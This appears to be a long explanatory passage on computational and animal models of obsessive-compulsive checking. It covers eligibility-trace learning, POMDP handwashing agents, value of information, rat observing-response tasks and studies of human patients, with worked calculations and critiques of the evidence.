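Sakai and colleagues gave each action two eligibility traces instead of the usual one. At each step, the positive trace is multiplied by ν⁺ and the negative trace by ν⁻. Every action's score then changes by αδ times its positive trace if the prediction error δ is positive, or αδ times its negative trace if δ is negative. The rest of the update is the same as with a single trace.

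Suppose a man checks his door. One step later relief produces an error of +1, and three steps later the doubt returns and produces an error of −1.5. If both traces shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step, the check's net credit is

0.9 × 1 − 0.9³ × 1.5 ≈ −0.19

and he becomes less likely to check again. If the negative trace shrinks to 0.3 at each step, the net credit is

0.9 × 1 − 0.3³ × 1.5 ≈ +0.86

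Now less than 3% of the later loss counts against the check, so the habit grows. The loss still counts in full against whatever he did just before the doubt returned, even if that action did not cause it. In this example, the credit for checking turns positive once ν⁻ falls below about 0.84, so a fairly small imbalance would be enough to strengthen the habit.

In the two-state world, the imbalance acts on the abnormal reaction. Both teams used a discount rate of 0.5. If the agent always performs the compulsion when obsessed and otherwise ignores intrusive thoughts, the correct value of the obsession state is −0.68. A single abnormal reaction then has these consequences:

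- Entering the obsession state produces an immediate error of −0.34. Even a short trace charges this to the abnormal reaction in full.
- Each compulsion that fails produces an error of −0.67.
- Each compulsion that succeeds produces an error of +0.67.

A compulsion is as likely to succeed as to fail. With equal traces, the later errors from success and failure cancel on average, leaving the abnormal reaction with a credit of −0.34. With ν⁺ at 0.9 and ν⁻ at 0.3, relief affects the credit for the abnormal reaction much more strongly than failure does, and the average credit rises to +0.09. The agent therefore learns to react to intrusive thoughts, because reacting can lead to relief.

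This calculation assumes that the agent starts with correct values, but its result agrees with the simulations. *Studying the OCD cycle* (2022), a summary by the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), where some of the team worked, reports that agents learnt obsessive-compulsive behaviour when ν⁻ was much smaller than ν⁺. Skinner's loop also needed hits to count for more than misses, but in this model the two count equally for the latest action and unequally only for earlier ones.

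A programmer can produce checking much more directly by rewarding it. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a simulated agent a bonus for returning to a checkpoint on its way to a goal. With a constant bonus, the agent either ignored the checkpoint or circled back to it endlessly, depending on the size of the bonus. When the bonus halved with each visit, the total could never exceed twice the first bonus, and the amount of checking rose gradually with the bonus size. Checking stopped after Prasad removed the bonus. Prasad's agent was responding correctly to its rewards, whereas the agent with unequal traces keeps reacting to intrusive thoughts even though this loses it points.

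### Blocking the compulsion

The standard behavioural therapy for OCD has patients face an obsession without performing the compulsion. According to Univ Journal, a Japanese news site for higher education, simulating this therapy reduced the model's symptoms. The two-state world suggests why. If the agent cannot perform the compulsion, an obsession lasts ten steps on average instead of two. By the time relief comes, the trace of the abnormal reaction has faded further, and the obsession state has become worse to enter.

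The table extends the earlier calculation to an agent that never performs the compulsion and whose values have adjusted to this. It gives the average credit a single abnormal reaction receives.

| ν⁺ | ν⁻ | Compulsion available | Compulsion blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.19 |

Blocking the compulsion reverses the learning in the second row but not in the third, where the positive trace lasts long enough for even late relief to reinforce the reaction. This fits NAIST's prediction from the model that patients with a very large imbalance may not respond to behavioural therapy alone. But the difference between 0.9 and 0.95 is small, so a clinic would have to measure a patient's traces very precisely to predict whether therapy alone would work.

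The explanation also differs from the usual one for avoidance, in which omitting a ritual helps because the learner finds out that no harm follows. The two-state world doesn't represent feared harms such as burglars or germs, so the agent has no belief about danger to correct. In the model, therapy works only by changing when relief arrives. The model therefore leaves out what a patient learns in therapy when they leave a door unchecked and no burglary follows.

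### Gains and losses that arrive three choices later

Sakai and colleagues looked for the imbalance in people by having 45 patients with OCD and 168 healthy volunteers play a computer game for money. On each trial the players saw two stimuli and chose one. Each of the eight stimuli was worth +40, +10, −10 or −40. Half of them gave their outcome immediately and the other half three trials later, after the player had made other choices that might seem responsible. Sato and colleagues' description of the game implies 660 choices per player.

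Patients learnt about the immediate stimuli as well as the healthy volunteers did, but worse about the delayed ones. General inattention or a lack of interest in the money should have harmed both kinds of learning, so neither readily explains this difference. The researchers then found the values of ν⁺ and ν⁻ that best reproduced each player's choices. In patients, ν⁻ was much smaller than ν⁺. Many healthy volunteers showed a milder version of the same imbalance, and those with a larger imbalance tended to have more obsessive-compulsive tendencies.

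The fitting assumes that people learn with something like an eligibility trace. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) supports this assumption. After a single reward at the end of a sequence of choices, a learner with a trace should change its earlier choices, while a learner without one should change only the last. People's behaviour and bodily responses showed clear signs of a trace. The experiment used rewards, so it does not show whether people keep a separate trace for punishments.

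### The link with serotonin

Serotonin reuptake inhibitors, which raise levels of the chemical messenger serotonin between nerve cells, are usually the first medicine prescribed for OCD. Across the patients, the imbalance shrank with increasing dose and disappeared at higher doses. This does not establish that the drug lengthened the negative trace. Doctors choose doses partly by how ill patients are and how well they tolerate the drug, so patients on high doses may differ from the rest in other ways.

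Tanaka, Shishida and colleagues (2009) provide better evidence of cause in an earlier experiment, *Serotonin Affects Association of Aversive Outcomes to Past Actions*, because they changed volunteers' serotonin by altering their intake of tryptophan, from which the body makes it. When their serotonin was low, the volunteers learned more slowly from delayed punishment. Those with more tryptophan in their blood also had longer fitted traces for punished choices. Saori Tanaka was also a senior member of the 2022 team, so an independent replication would be valuable.

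Trials of the drugs have given mixed results. Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, gave 32 healthy volunteers a serotonin reuptake inhibitor for at least three weeks and another 32 a placebo. The drug reduced learning from punishment. In one earlier trial they review, a week of treatment improved learning from punishment and weakened learning from reward, while in another, two weeks improved both. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a meta-analysis, finds that higher serotonin is modestly associated with stronger learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment (standardised difference 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.59).

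These results bear on the trace model only indirectly. The volunteers in Langley and colleagues' experiment saw the result of each choice within seconds, before making another, so the experiment measured how much they learnt from a loss, not how far back they assigned it. A drug could make people learn less from a loss but assign it to choices further back. A similar placebo-controlled trial with delayed losses, preferably in patients, could settle whether escitalopram lengthens the negative trace.

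### The same choices from a different learner

A fitted parameter is the value that makes a model match a person's choices as closely as possible. It can show that patients and healthy people choose differently and summarise the difference in one number. But the fitting procedure returns a value of ν⁻ for any player, including one whose brain has no such trace.

Sato and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had no separate traces for good and bad outcomes. It had two learning systems and averaged their estimates. One system stores a separate value for each action and changes it only when the agent takes that action. The other uses a successor representation, which describes each action by the actions likely to follow it:

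Q(A) = Σ M(A, B) × w(B)

Here M(A, B) is how often the agent expects to take action B from the moment it takes A, with later occasions counting for less, and w(B) is a weight learned from prediction errors. If relief raises the weight on the compulsion by 0.1, the value of any action that leads to a compulsion on the next step rises by about 0.05 at a discount rate of 0.5. The successor system spreads credit to earlier actions in this way, much as a long trace does.

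The agent's successor system learnt mainly from positive errors and its other system mainly from negative ones. Each system had a learning rate of 0.09 for its main kind of error and 0.01 for the other kind. In the two-state world, this agent kept returning to the obsession state. Agents with only one of the systems, or with both learning equally from positive and negative errors, learnt to ignore the intrusive thoughts.

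When the lopsided agent played the game with delayed payouts, it too did worse on the delayed stimuli. Sato and colleagues fitted Sakai's model to its choices, and in most runs the fitted trace was longer for positive errors than for negative ones. The patients' fitted values are therefore evidence that they learn differently from delayed outcomes, but not that unequal traces are the cause. They also don't show whether the learning difference came before the OCD, since years of living with OCD could change how people learn.

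### How the loop restarts itself

The lopsided agent relapsed because relief had spread so much credit that both choices in the relief state had positive values. Ignoring the thoughts had a slightly higher value at first, but it brings neither reward nor punishment, so each time the agent ignored them, that value moved closer to its true level of 0. The value of the abnormal reaction stayed above 0 for longer because the agent was not trying it. Eventually reacting had the higher value, and the agent went back into the obsession state. Acting on an overestimate normally corrects it, but here it led to another compulsion and more relief, which raised the estimate again.

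The result depends a good deal on the settings:

- Over 50,000 steps the cycle eventually died out. It persisted when the researchers made the estimates decay by 0.1% per step, or when they let the successor representation gradually stop changing.
- When the agent chose the higher-valued action almost every time, the cycle on average did not develop.
- When the agent chose much more randomly, at the level used in the 2022 model, every version they tried spent about half its time or more in the obsession state, including the supposedly healthy ones.
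- With eight alternatives to the abnormal reaction instead of one, the cycle hardly developed at all.

Sato and colleagues compare the last result to a person so absorbed in an intrusive thought that they can think of little else to do. The comparison is reasonable, but the result also shows how much the cycle depends on having only two choices in each state.

### Where the two models disagree

The models make different predictions about planning. In a common test, a first choice leads to one pair of options 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. Someone who wins after the rarer transition should switch their first choice, because the other option leads to the winning pair more often. Several studies have found that patients with OCD plan less in this way, which researchers usually attribute to an excess of habit.

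Unequal traces alone do not reproduce this deficit. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, a learner with unequal traces scored about as high for planning on the standard analysis as one with equal traces. The two-system agent with unequal traces scored clearly lower than an agent that used only the successor system. However, a two-system agent that learnt equally from good and bad outcomes also scored low, although it had no trouble with obsessions. A more specific prediction is that the two-system agent with unequal traces should take the type of transition into account less after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one.

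The prediction seems to hold for one group of 48 patients but not for an earlier group of 32. Among 1,413 people from the general population, the 58 with the highest symptom scores showed a marginal effect in the opposite direction. The original two-system model also cannot explain why patients planned normally when the test used losses instead of rewards.

It is also unclear which way the imbalance runs. Sato and colleagues built a second simulated world, in which entering the obsession state is itself punished and the compulsion prolongs the obsession. In that world, bursts of compulsion came from an agent with the reverse imbalance, whose successor system learnt mainly from outcomes that were worse than expected. The large punishment for entering the obsession lowered the value of the harmless actions before it, so intrusive thoughts and compulsions looked better by comparison. The researchers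 admit that this world may be ad hoc, and the bursts disappeared under some settings. Still, a theory that can explain compulsion by either too much memory for relief or too much memory for punishment needs independent evidence about which world is closer to patients' experience. The second world fits many patients' reports better, since checking often increases the doubt it is meant to settle.

### Newer evidence on learning in OCD

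Recent studies do not agree on a single learning problem in OCD, whether unequal traces or something else. In *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, Vahedi, Bahic and colleagues found that patients learnt less well from feedback, both when they acted and when they watched someone else. Patients' brain responses were unusual mostly after positive feedback, and the researchers conclude that OCD alters the processing of reward but not of punishment. This result counts against the trace model, which locates the main abnormality in learning from bad outcomes. However, a brain response to the latest outcome is weak evidence of how far back a person assigns credit. People with social anxiety showed similar results, which suggests that the problem is not specific to compulsion.

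*Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* explains patients' choices by lower learning rates and a stronger Pavlovian bias, the tendency to act when a cue signals reward and hold back when it signals loss. None of the models it compares includes traces, so it offers an alternative to Sakai's model but does not test that model. A review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, cites evidence for unusually high learning rates in OCD and notes that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate.

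In *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty*, Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026) object to explanations based on relief from anxiety because most anxious people never develop compulsions. The trace model can account for this, since relief is available to everybody but only people with a large enough imbalance would learn to seek it through an obsession.

Their own explanation is that patients learn well about the task in front of them but fail to apply what they learn to a larger goal. They tested 20 patients and a similar number of healthy volunteers in an archery game. Cannons fired targets one after another from positions clustered around a hidden spaceship, which was worth a large bonus at the end. Both groups got better at hitting the targets from each cannon, but only the healthy volunteers got better at guessing where a new cannon would be. Patients mostly stayed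 with each cannon until it ran out of targets, even though moving on would have taught them more about the spaceship.

Staying too long with one cannon resembles checking. Unequal traces do not obviously predict it, because the archers saw at once how far they had missed, so no punishment arrived late. But the patients' final shot at the spaceship was only slightly less accurate than the volunteers', so they may have learnt more about its position than their earlier shots suggested. Each explanation could also be true of different patients. Giving the same people the archery game and the game with delayed payouts would show whether those who fail to use the larger pattern also have the shortest memory for losses.

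## A simulated agent that keeps washing and checking its hands

An agent can behave compulsively without any fault in how it learns. In *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024) simulated agents that learn nothing from reward or punishment and always follow the best plan given their beliefs. Some still washed and checked their hands repeatedly because they held false beliefs.

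### Cooking with hands that may be dirty

The agents cook dinner for guests and may pass on germs. Their hands are either clean or dirty, but the agents cannot see which. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choice in which the agent cannot see the true state and acts on a belief about it. At each step an agent has three options:

- It can cook. Dinner goes well if its hands are clean, but the guests fall ill if they are dirty. Cooking can also make clean hands dirty.
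- It can wash, at a small cost. Washing may clean dirty hands, and clean hands stay clean.
- It can check, also at a small cost. Checking leaves the hands as they are but gives a hint about their state, which may be wrong.

Nine numbers define a world, including the chance that a wash works, the accuracy of a check and the penalty for making the guests ill. Each agent has its own version of all nine, which it uses to plan and to update its belief, but the true numbers determine what happens to its hands. If washing works 90% of the time but the agent believes it works 50% of the time, its hands become clean faster than it comes to believe they are clean.

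### How many washes are enough

Let b be the agent's probability that its hands are dirty, and q the chance it gives a wash of cleaning dirty hands. Each wash changes its belief to

b(1 − q)

Washing gives no feedback in this model, so the agent has only its own expectation to go on. A check does give feedback. If the agent thinks a check recognises dirty hands with probability d and clean hands with probability c, its new belief is

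b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)c] if the hands look clean

bd / [bd + (1 − b)(1 − c)] if they look dirty

If each check is right 90% of the time, an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance its hands are dirty lowers that estimate to 10% when they look clean and raises it to 90% when they look dirty.

Suppose an agent starts out certain that its hands are dirty and will cook only once it puts the probability of that below 5%. It needs two washes if it thinks each wash has a 90% chance of working, and five if it thinks the chance is 50%.

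| Believed chance that a wash works | Belief after one wash | Washes to get below 5% | Washes to get below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 | 24 |

If each wash actually has a 90% chance of cleaning the hands, two washes leave a 1% chance that they are still dirty. The doubtful agent's other three washes lower that risk by less than one percentage point, although the agent estimates that each one halves the remaining risk.

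Before a single dinner, another wash reduces the expected loss by b × q × S, where S is the loss if the guests fall ill. The agent should keep washing as long as this reduction exceeds the loss from the wash itself. If S is ten times as large, the belief at which the agent should stop falls to a tenth, for example from 5% to 0.5%. An agent that trusts washing then needs one more wash, while one that thinks washing works a fifth of the time needs ten more.

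### When a check is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected benefit of an observation. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea back to work from 1966. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) prove in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* that this value is never negative, leaving aside the cost of the observation, because an agent can always ignore what it observes and be no worse off on average. The value is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it observed. A check is therefore worth making only if some possible result would change the agent's next action and the expected gain from that change exceeds the cost of checking.

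Arora and colleagues use the example of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other leading to a reward of 100. Guessing earns 50 on average. Listening at the doors reveals where the tiger is but subtracts 1 from the reward, so an agent that listens first earns 99. Listening a second time would not help, because in this version the first result is always right.

Suppose an agent is about to cook for guests. It loses 100 points if it makes them ill, 10 points for washing its hands, and 1 point for checking whether they are clean. Washing always works, and a check is right 90% of the time. Before cooking, the agent may check once and then wash once.

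| Belief that hands are dirty | Best action without a check | If hands look clean | If hands look dirty | Gain from checking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cook | Cook | Cook | 0 |
| 2% | Cook | Cook | Wash | 0.6 |
| 5% | Cook | Cook | Wash | 3.1 |
| 20% | Wash | Cook | Wash | 5.4 |
| 60% | Wash | Wash | Wash | 0 |

If the agent starts with a 1% chance that its hands are dirty, hands that look dirty are still about 92% likely to be clean, so it cooks whatever the check shows. At 2%, a bad result would make it wash, but the expected benefit is too small to justify the check. At 60%, it washes whatever the check shows. Laouar and colleagues likewise note that an observation can greatly change a belief without changing the best action. Their planning program saves computation by ignoring observations of low value. The same two conditions apply when an AI system rechecks its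 own answer: the result must be able to change what it does, and the expected benefit must justify the check.

The example also suggests why doubt about washing leads to checking. An agent that trusts washing completely has no reason to check after one wash. If the agent thinks washing works half the time, its estimate of the chance that its hands are dirty falls from 90% to 45% after one wash, then to about 23% and 11% after the next two. At each of these levels a check would gain it between 3 and 6 points, so its doubt keeps it in the range where checking is worthwhile.

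### Which false beliefs lead to repetition

Rigoux and colleagues selected 100 worlds in which an agent with accurate beliefs would wash, check and cook, but would never repeat a wash or a check between dinners. Any agent that repeated either one between dinners in these worlds must have held at least one false belief. The researchers classed an agent as compulsive if it did this at least once in 200 runs of 1,000 actions. They generated agents with random beliefs until each world had 50 compulsive and 50 non-compulsive agents, for a total of 5,000 of each.

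The table shows the average error in each belief, with a minus sign for an underestimate. The researchers scaled the three costs to add up to 1. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within them.

| Belief | Error, non-compulsive | Error, compulsive | Size of d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wash works | −0.04 | −0.37 | 1.17 | 0.006 |
| Cost of illness | −0.02 | +0.15 | 0.87 | 0.064 |
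| Cost of washing | +0.02 | −0.11 | 0.85 | 0.087 |
| Cost of checking | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.133 |
| Chance that a check recognises clean hands | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.451 |
| Chance that a check recognises dirty hands | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.500 |
| Chance that cooking soils the hands | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.19 | 0.463 |
| Discount rate | −0.01 | +0.04 | 0.20 | 0.471 |

Distrust in washing separated the groups most clearly, but Rigoux and colleagues go too far in concluding that compulsive agents differed in this belief only. With 5,000 agents per group, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so they drew 20 agents from each group 10,000 times and averaged the p-values. This is a reasonable guard against overstating small differences, but it makes a p-value of 0.064 poor evidence that the feared cost doesn't matter. The researchers themselves count a d of 0.8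 as large, and a single comparison of 20 agents with 20 others that showed a d of 0.87 would have a p-value just under 0.01. The average is higher because some draws happened to show a much smaller difference.

The three costs also add up to 1, so an agent that overestimates the cost of illness by 0.15 must underestimate the combined cost of washing and checking by 0.15. And the simulation contained few extreme fears. The researchers drew all combinations of costs with equal probability, so only about 1% make illness more than nine times as bad as washing and checking together. Someone afraid of killing their guests would probably put the ratio much higher.

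A second set of simulations made one belief false at a time and gives better evidence that distrust and fear play different roles. Nearly all the agents that greatly underestimated how well washing works had compulsive episodes, and most of their actions were part of one. Agents that only overestimated the threat sometimes began an episode, but it usually involved just one or two repetitions. This is expected, because an agent that trusts washing needs few extra washes even when it is very afraid.

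Rigoux and colleagues predict from this that a greater threat should make compulsive episodes more frequent but not longer. The same calculation suggests that a greater threat would also lengthen episodes in people who already distrust their preventive actions. The researchers acknowledge that they studied each belief's direct effect, not how beliefs might combine.

An agent can also distrust washing so much that it stops washing. If illness loses it 100 points and each wash loses it 10, an agent that gives washing less than a 10% chance of working should not wash when it faces only one dinner, even if its hands are certainly dirty. The main comparison leaves out agents that gave up in this way, because it includes only those whose plans contained all three actions.

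Compulsive agents were also more certain that their hands were clean before they cooked, putting the chance at 87.5% on average, compared with 74.8% in the other group. Rigoux and colleagues connect this with the perfectionism often seen in OCD. Distrust of washing may not explain it alone, because an agent that expects each further wash to achieve less should settle for less certainty before a single dinner. The compulsive agents' higher standard may come from their greater fear of illness or from seeing little downside to washing.

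The agents mostly repeated checks if they assumed a small penalty for checking, and washes if they assumed a small penalty for washing. When the researchers included agents that never checked, 97.7% of the compulsive ones repeated only washes.

### Doubting one's actions or doubting that things stay put

An earlier theory describes the doubt more broadly. *Searching for an anchor in an unpredictable world* (2020), by Isaac Fradkin and colleagues, proposes that people with OCD have difficulty using the past to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. The technical term for this is excessive uncertainty about state transitions. In *Doubting what you already know* (2020), Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues compare it to putting a wallet in a bag with a hole in it, where remembering that you put the wallet there doesn't assure you that it is still there.

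Suppose an agent trusts washing but thinks that at every step its hands have a 10% chance of switching between clean and dirty by themselves. If it is 99% sure its hands are clean and then does nothing, it will be 89% sure after one step and 81% sure after two. It has to keep checking because it grows less certain over time, whereas an agent that distrusts washing has trouble becoming certain in the first place.

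In the handwashing model, hands become dirty only through cooking, and the two groups did not differ in their beliefs about that risk. This is not evidence against Fradkin's theory, because in the model the state of the hands cannot change while the agent waits.

Fradkin and colleagues tested the theory on 58 people from the general population, about 40% of whom scored above the clinical cut-off for obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Three arrows each pointed left or right, and one of them predicted where a circle would appear. Partway through, a different arrow became the useful one. The researchers fitted a model to estimate how likely each person thought it was that the useful arrow had just changed, and the estimates were higher for people with more symptoms. If OCD were mainly a problem of inflexibility, these people should have clung to the old arrow, but they did not. They also did not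 revise their beliefs excessively after feedback, although the theory had suggested they would.

Nothing the participants did could affect the circle, so distrust in preventive actions does not directly explain this result. Rigoux and colleagues argue that such distrust may cause broader doubts, but they did not simulate whether the distrust would spread to a task like this one. An experiment could compare the theories by using some states that change by themselves and others that change only when the person acts.

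Evidence from patients gives the distrust account some indirect support. In studies that Rigoux and colleagues cite, patients rated OCD-related misfortunes as no more common than other people did, but felt more vulnerable to them. *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* (2025) describes low confidence despite intact performance. In *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026), lower self-confidence predicted that people would log a symptom within the next four hours, and predicted this better than anxiety did. However, general self-confidence differs from trust in a particular preventive act.

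Other findings count against any explanation in which patients act sensibly on false beliefs. A review by Szalisznyó and Silverstein (2021), *Computational Predictions for OCD Pathophysiology and Treatment*, describes an experiment in which patients formed an accurate picture of their surroundings but used it less to guide their actions. Vaghi and colleagues' patients showed a similar gap between knowledge and action, but they were acting to earn money, so they might still distrust actions meant to prevent harm.

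### A correct plan from a false belief

In Skinner's explanation, a ritual develops from a history of accidental rewards. The handwashing agent calculates its plan, so it could wash five times on its first day, without any such history. It also differs from the agent with unequal traces, which becomes compulsive because it gives relief too much credit.

The two explanations predict different responses to new information. If the agent's belief about washing changed from 50% to 90%, its next bout would shrink from five washes to two. A habit built by accidental reward should fade more slowly, over many unrewarded repetitions. An experimenter could give people convincing evidence that a preventive action works and see whether they immediately repeat it less. A slow decline would not rule out false beliefs, since people may take time to be convinced.

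The agent's washing is compulsive but not superstitious, because washing does clean dirty hands. Rigoux and colleagues suggest that their account might extend to rituals that achieve nothing, such as tapping to prevent an accident. Distrust can explain only part of these rituals. If a person gives tapping a 20% chance of working, their doubt explains why they tap 14 times. But 20% is still too high for an action with no effect, and this excess trust explains why they tap at all.

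### What the agent could learn if it were able to

Rigoux and colleagues set the agents' beliefs in advance and kept them fixed, so an agent that underestimates how well washing works still underestimates it by the same amount after 200,000 actions. Even guests falling ill does not change its belief about its hands, because only checking provides information. The model can show what a false belief would lead to, but not where the belief comes from or why experience fails to correct it.

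The agent may keep washing partly because repeated washing makes it harder to learn how well a single wash works. Suppose it can reliably see whether its hands are clean, and is trying to learn whether a wash works 50% or 90% of the time. If it washes dirty hands once and finds them clean, that result is 1.8 times as likely at the higher rate. If it washes five times before looking, the chance of clean hands is 97% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher, so finding them clean barely favours the higher rate. It would have to find its hands clean after about 18 of these five-wash rituals to get as much evidence as from one clean result after a single wash.

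Rigoux and colleagues' non-compulsive agents always cooked straight after washing, while the compulsive ones did so only 26% of the time and otherwise washed or checked again. In an agent that learnt from reward, the extra actions would further separate the first wash from the successful dinner, and some of the credit could go to the later washes and checks, much as the dead button took credit from the lever.

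To learn about washing in this way, an agent would also have to be unsure how well it works. Each agent in the model instead holds a single fixed estimate, so a firm belief that washing works half the time is represented the same way as a guess. Rigoux and colleagues say that representing this uncertainty would make simulations this large impractical. A smaller simulation with one world and a few dozen learning agents could still test whether stopping the agents after a single wash corrects their belief.

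## Excessive checking in rats and in people with OCD

Whether a check is excessive depends on what it could reveal. The designers of a simulation know this because they write the rules, but it is usually unclear with a real animal. The observing response task solves this problem with three levers. Two are on either side of a food tray, and only one of them, the active lever, delivers sugar pellets at any given time. Which lever is active changes unpredictably and without a signal. The third lever, on the opposite wall, never delivers food, but pressing it turns on a light above the active lever.

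A press that turns on the light is a functional check. If the rat presses again while the light is still on, the press has no effect, and researchers call it non-functional. "Functional" means only that the check provides information, which may not be worth the trip across the cage.

### A drug that makes rats check

Researchers first studied checking in rats by giving them quinpirole, a drug that activates two types of receptor for the chemical messenger dopamine. *Rats overexpressing the dopamine transporter display behavioral and neurobiological abnormalities* describes a typical procedure. A rat gets ten injections over five weeks, and after each injection it explores a large glass table with four small boxes on it. By the tenth session, a treated rat typically returns to one favourite spot unusually often and quickly, and visits fewer other places in between. According to *A virtual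 library for behavioral performance in standard conditions*, treated rats walk much more than untreated ones but keep to a much smaller part of the table.

These returns look like checking, but nobody knows what the rat could learn from them. A 2014 experiment therefore gave quinpirole to rats trained on the three levers. According to *Free operant observing in humans* (Morein-Zamir, Shahper and colleagues, 2018), the drug increased both functional and non-functional checks. It did not change how much the rats pressed the food levers, so it had not simply made them more active. A second drug, which blocks the same receptors, reduced the extra checking.

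The later paper *Dissociable dopaminergic and pavlovian influences in goal-trackers and sign-trackers* suggests there is more than one kind of excessive checking. When a lever slides into the cage just before food arrives, some rats go to the lever (sign-trackers) and others go to the food tray (goal-trackers). Quinpirole increased functional checks in goal-trackers but not in sign-trackers. Sign-trackers made the most non-functional checks when the task became less predictable, and earlier treatment with quinpirole seemed to bring these back to normal. Because quinpirole increased one kind of checking and seemed to reduce the other, its effects may not be a reliable guide to either.

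### Are the useless checks habits?

In *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking*, Pickenhan and Milton (2026) studied these natural differences without drugs. They trained 119 rats, of which 51 were goal-trackers, 33 sign-trackers and 35 in between. In their version of the task, the light stayed on for 15 seconds and the rewarded lever changed every 20 to 120 seconds. Sign-trackers made more non-functional checks than goal-trackers.

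To find out whether checking was a habit, the researchers made the checks uninformative. In one test, the third lever no longer turned on any light. In another, it turned on a light midway between the food levers. Goal-trackers made fewer functional checks in both tests, while the other rats did not clearly cut back. Pickenhan and Milton take this to suggest that sign-trackers check out of habit.

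The evidence for this is weak. Each test was a single 21-minute session, so a rat that was slow to notice the change would have looked the same as one acting from habit. Male sign-trackers made more non-functional checks when the light stopped working, perhaps because they were trying harder to bring it back, which would mean that the light still mattered to them. The researchers classed presses in the 15 seconds after a check as non-functional, as they did when the light worked, but without the light the rat could not tell these presses from functional ones. The 11 female sign-trackers made fewer non-functional checks when the light was in the wrong place, which suggests that its information mattered to them.

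Sign-trackers may have pressed the third lever more often simply because it had signalled food before. The researchers had used the same lever to sort the rats, and it came before food 510 times, over 17 sessions of 30 trials each. Sign-trackers are by definition the rats that approach such a signal, much as pigeons peck a key that lights up before each feeding. The earlier experiment fits this explanation, because rats that had gone through the sorting made more non-functional checks than rats that had not. Sorting the rats with a different lever would show how much of the difference remains.

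### Checking despite shocks

Pickenhan and Milton then tested whether checking was compulsive. For 95 of the rats, each press on the third lever now had a 50% chance of giving a foot shock and a 50% chance of turning on the light. Most rats nearly stopped checking as the shocks got stronger. At the strongest shock level, 16 rats still made non-functional checks: 8 of the 26 sign-trackers, 5 of the 29 intermediate rats and 3 of the 40 goal-trackers.

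These rats gained very little by accepting shocks. Even the information from functional checks seems to have been of little use by then, since the rats as a whole earned as many pellets in the shock sessions as before. However, a rat counted as resistant to punishment if it made even one non-functional check at the highest level, and the resistant rats pressed few times. Pickenhan and Milton acknowledge that these rats may have been testing whether the shocks were still on that day. Sign-trackers also checked more to begin with, so the same proportional drop was more likely to leave them with a few presses. A longer series of shock sessions would distinguish rats that test the lever and stop from rats that continue.

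### People who pay to look

Morein-Zamir and colleagues adapted the task for people. Volunteers saw two shapes and pressed a key for either one. The active shape paid 50 pence after about 14 presses, and the active side switched every 16 seconds on average. Pressing a third key cost 5 pence and showed volunteers, for a second and a half, which side was active.

In the first experiment, 79 healthy volunteers each played one of four versions:

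| Version | Median looks per minute |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 4.2 |
| Coins take about twice as many presses | 4.7 |
| Active side switches more often | 5.2 |
| Pressing the wrong side sometimes loses 50 pence | 9.7 |

Across all the volunteers, only the risk of losing money clearly increased how often they looked. The volunteers then played the basic game. Although the researchers told those who had faced losses that there would be no more, this group still looked 8.1 times a minute on average, compared with 4.4 for those who had played the basic game all along. The difference lasted about eight of the ten minutes. In a second experiment, tripling the price of a look to 15 pence did not clearly change how often people looked, and they earned half as much.

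The researchers then compared 21 patients with OCD and 21 healthy volunteers. In the basic game, the patients looked a median of 7.7 times a minute and the volunteers 4.2 times. The active side switched nearly four times a minute, so the typical patient looked about twice per switch. At these rates, ten minutes of looking would cost a typical patient £3.85 and a typical volunteer about £2.08, but the patients did not win more coins.

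The patients' extra looks were excessive in a different sense from the sign-trackers' extra presses. Each look gave the patients current information, but they gathered more of it than they could put to good use. People rarely pressed again while the answer was still showing, partly because it disappeared so quickly.

When pressing the wrong side began to lose them money, the healthy volunteers looked more often, until they matched the patients. The patients did not look more often, which Morein-Zamir and colleagues interpret as rigidity. They reject the idea that the patients were already looking as much as anyone could, because another group had pressed the third key about 17 times a minute. But that group needed about three presses for each look, and saw the answer less often than people who needed only one. The patients may therefore have already had all the information they wanted.

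Poor memory probably doesn't cause the patients' extra looking, because the third key shows the current answer and they don't have to remember an earlier one. Distrust of memory may matter more for everyday checks, such as whether a door is locked. In their review, *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, Pickenhan and Milton (2024) report that patients generally remember as accurately as other people but trust their memories less, and that repeated checking increases this distrust.

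### When results stop governing behaviour

Habit theory holds that compulsions arise when behaviour no longer depends on its expected results. A person may first check a door to make sure it is locked, but after enough repetitions, the sight of the door triggers the check, whether or not the person expects to learn anything. Goal-directed behaviour, by contrast, depends on knowing what an action produces and still wanting that result.

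A common test of habit is outcome devaluation. As *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* explains, researchers train people or animals to work for a food and then make the food unattractive, for example by letting them eat their fill. Those who keep working for it are acting from habit, or at least not because they want the food.

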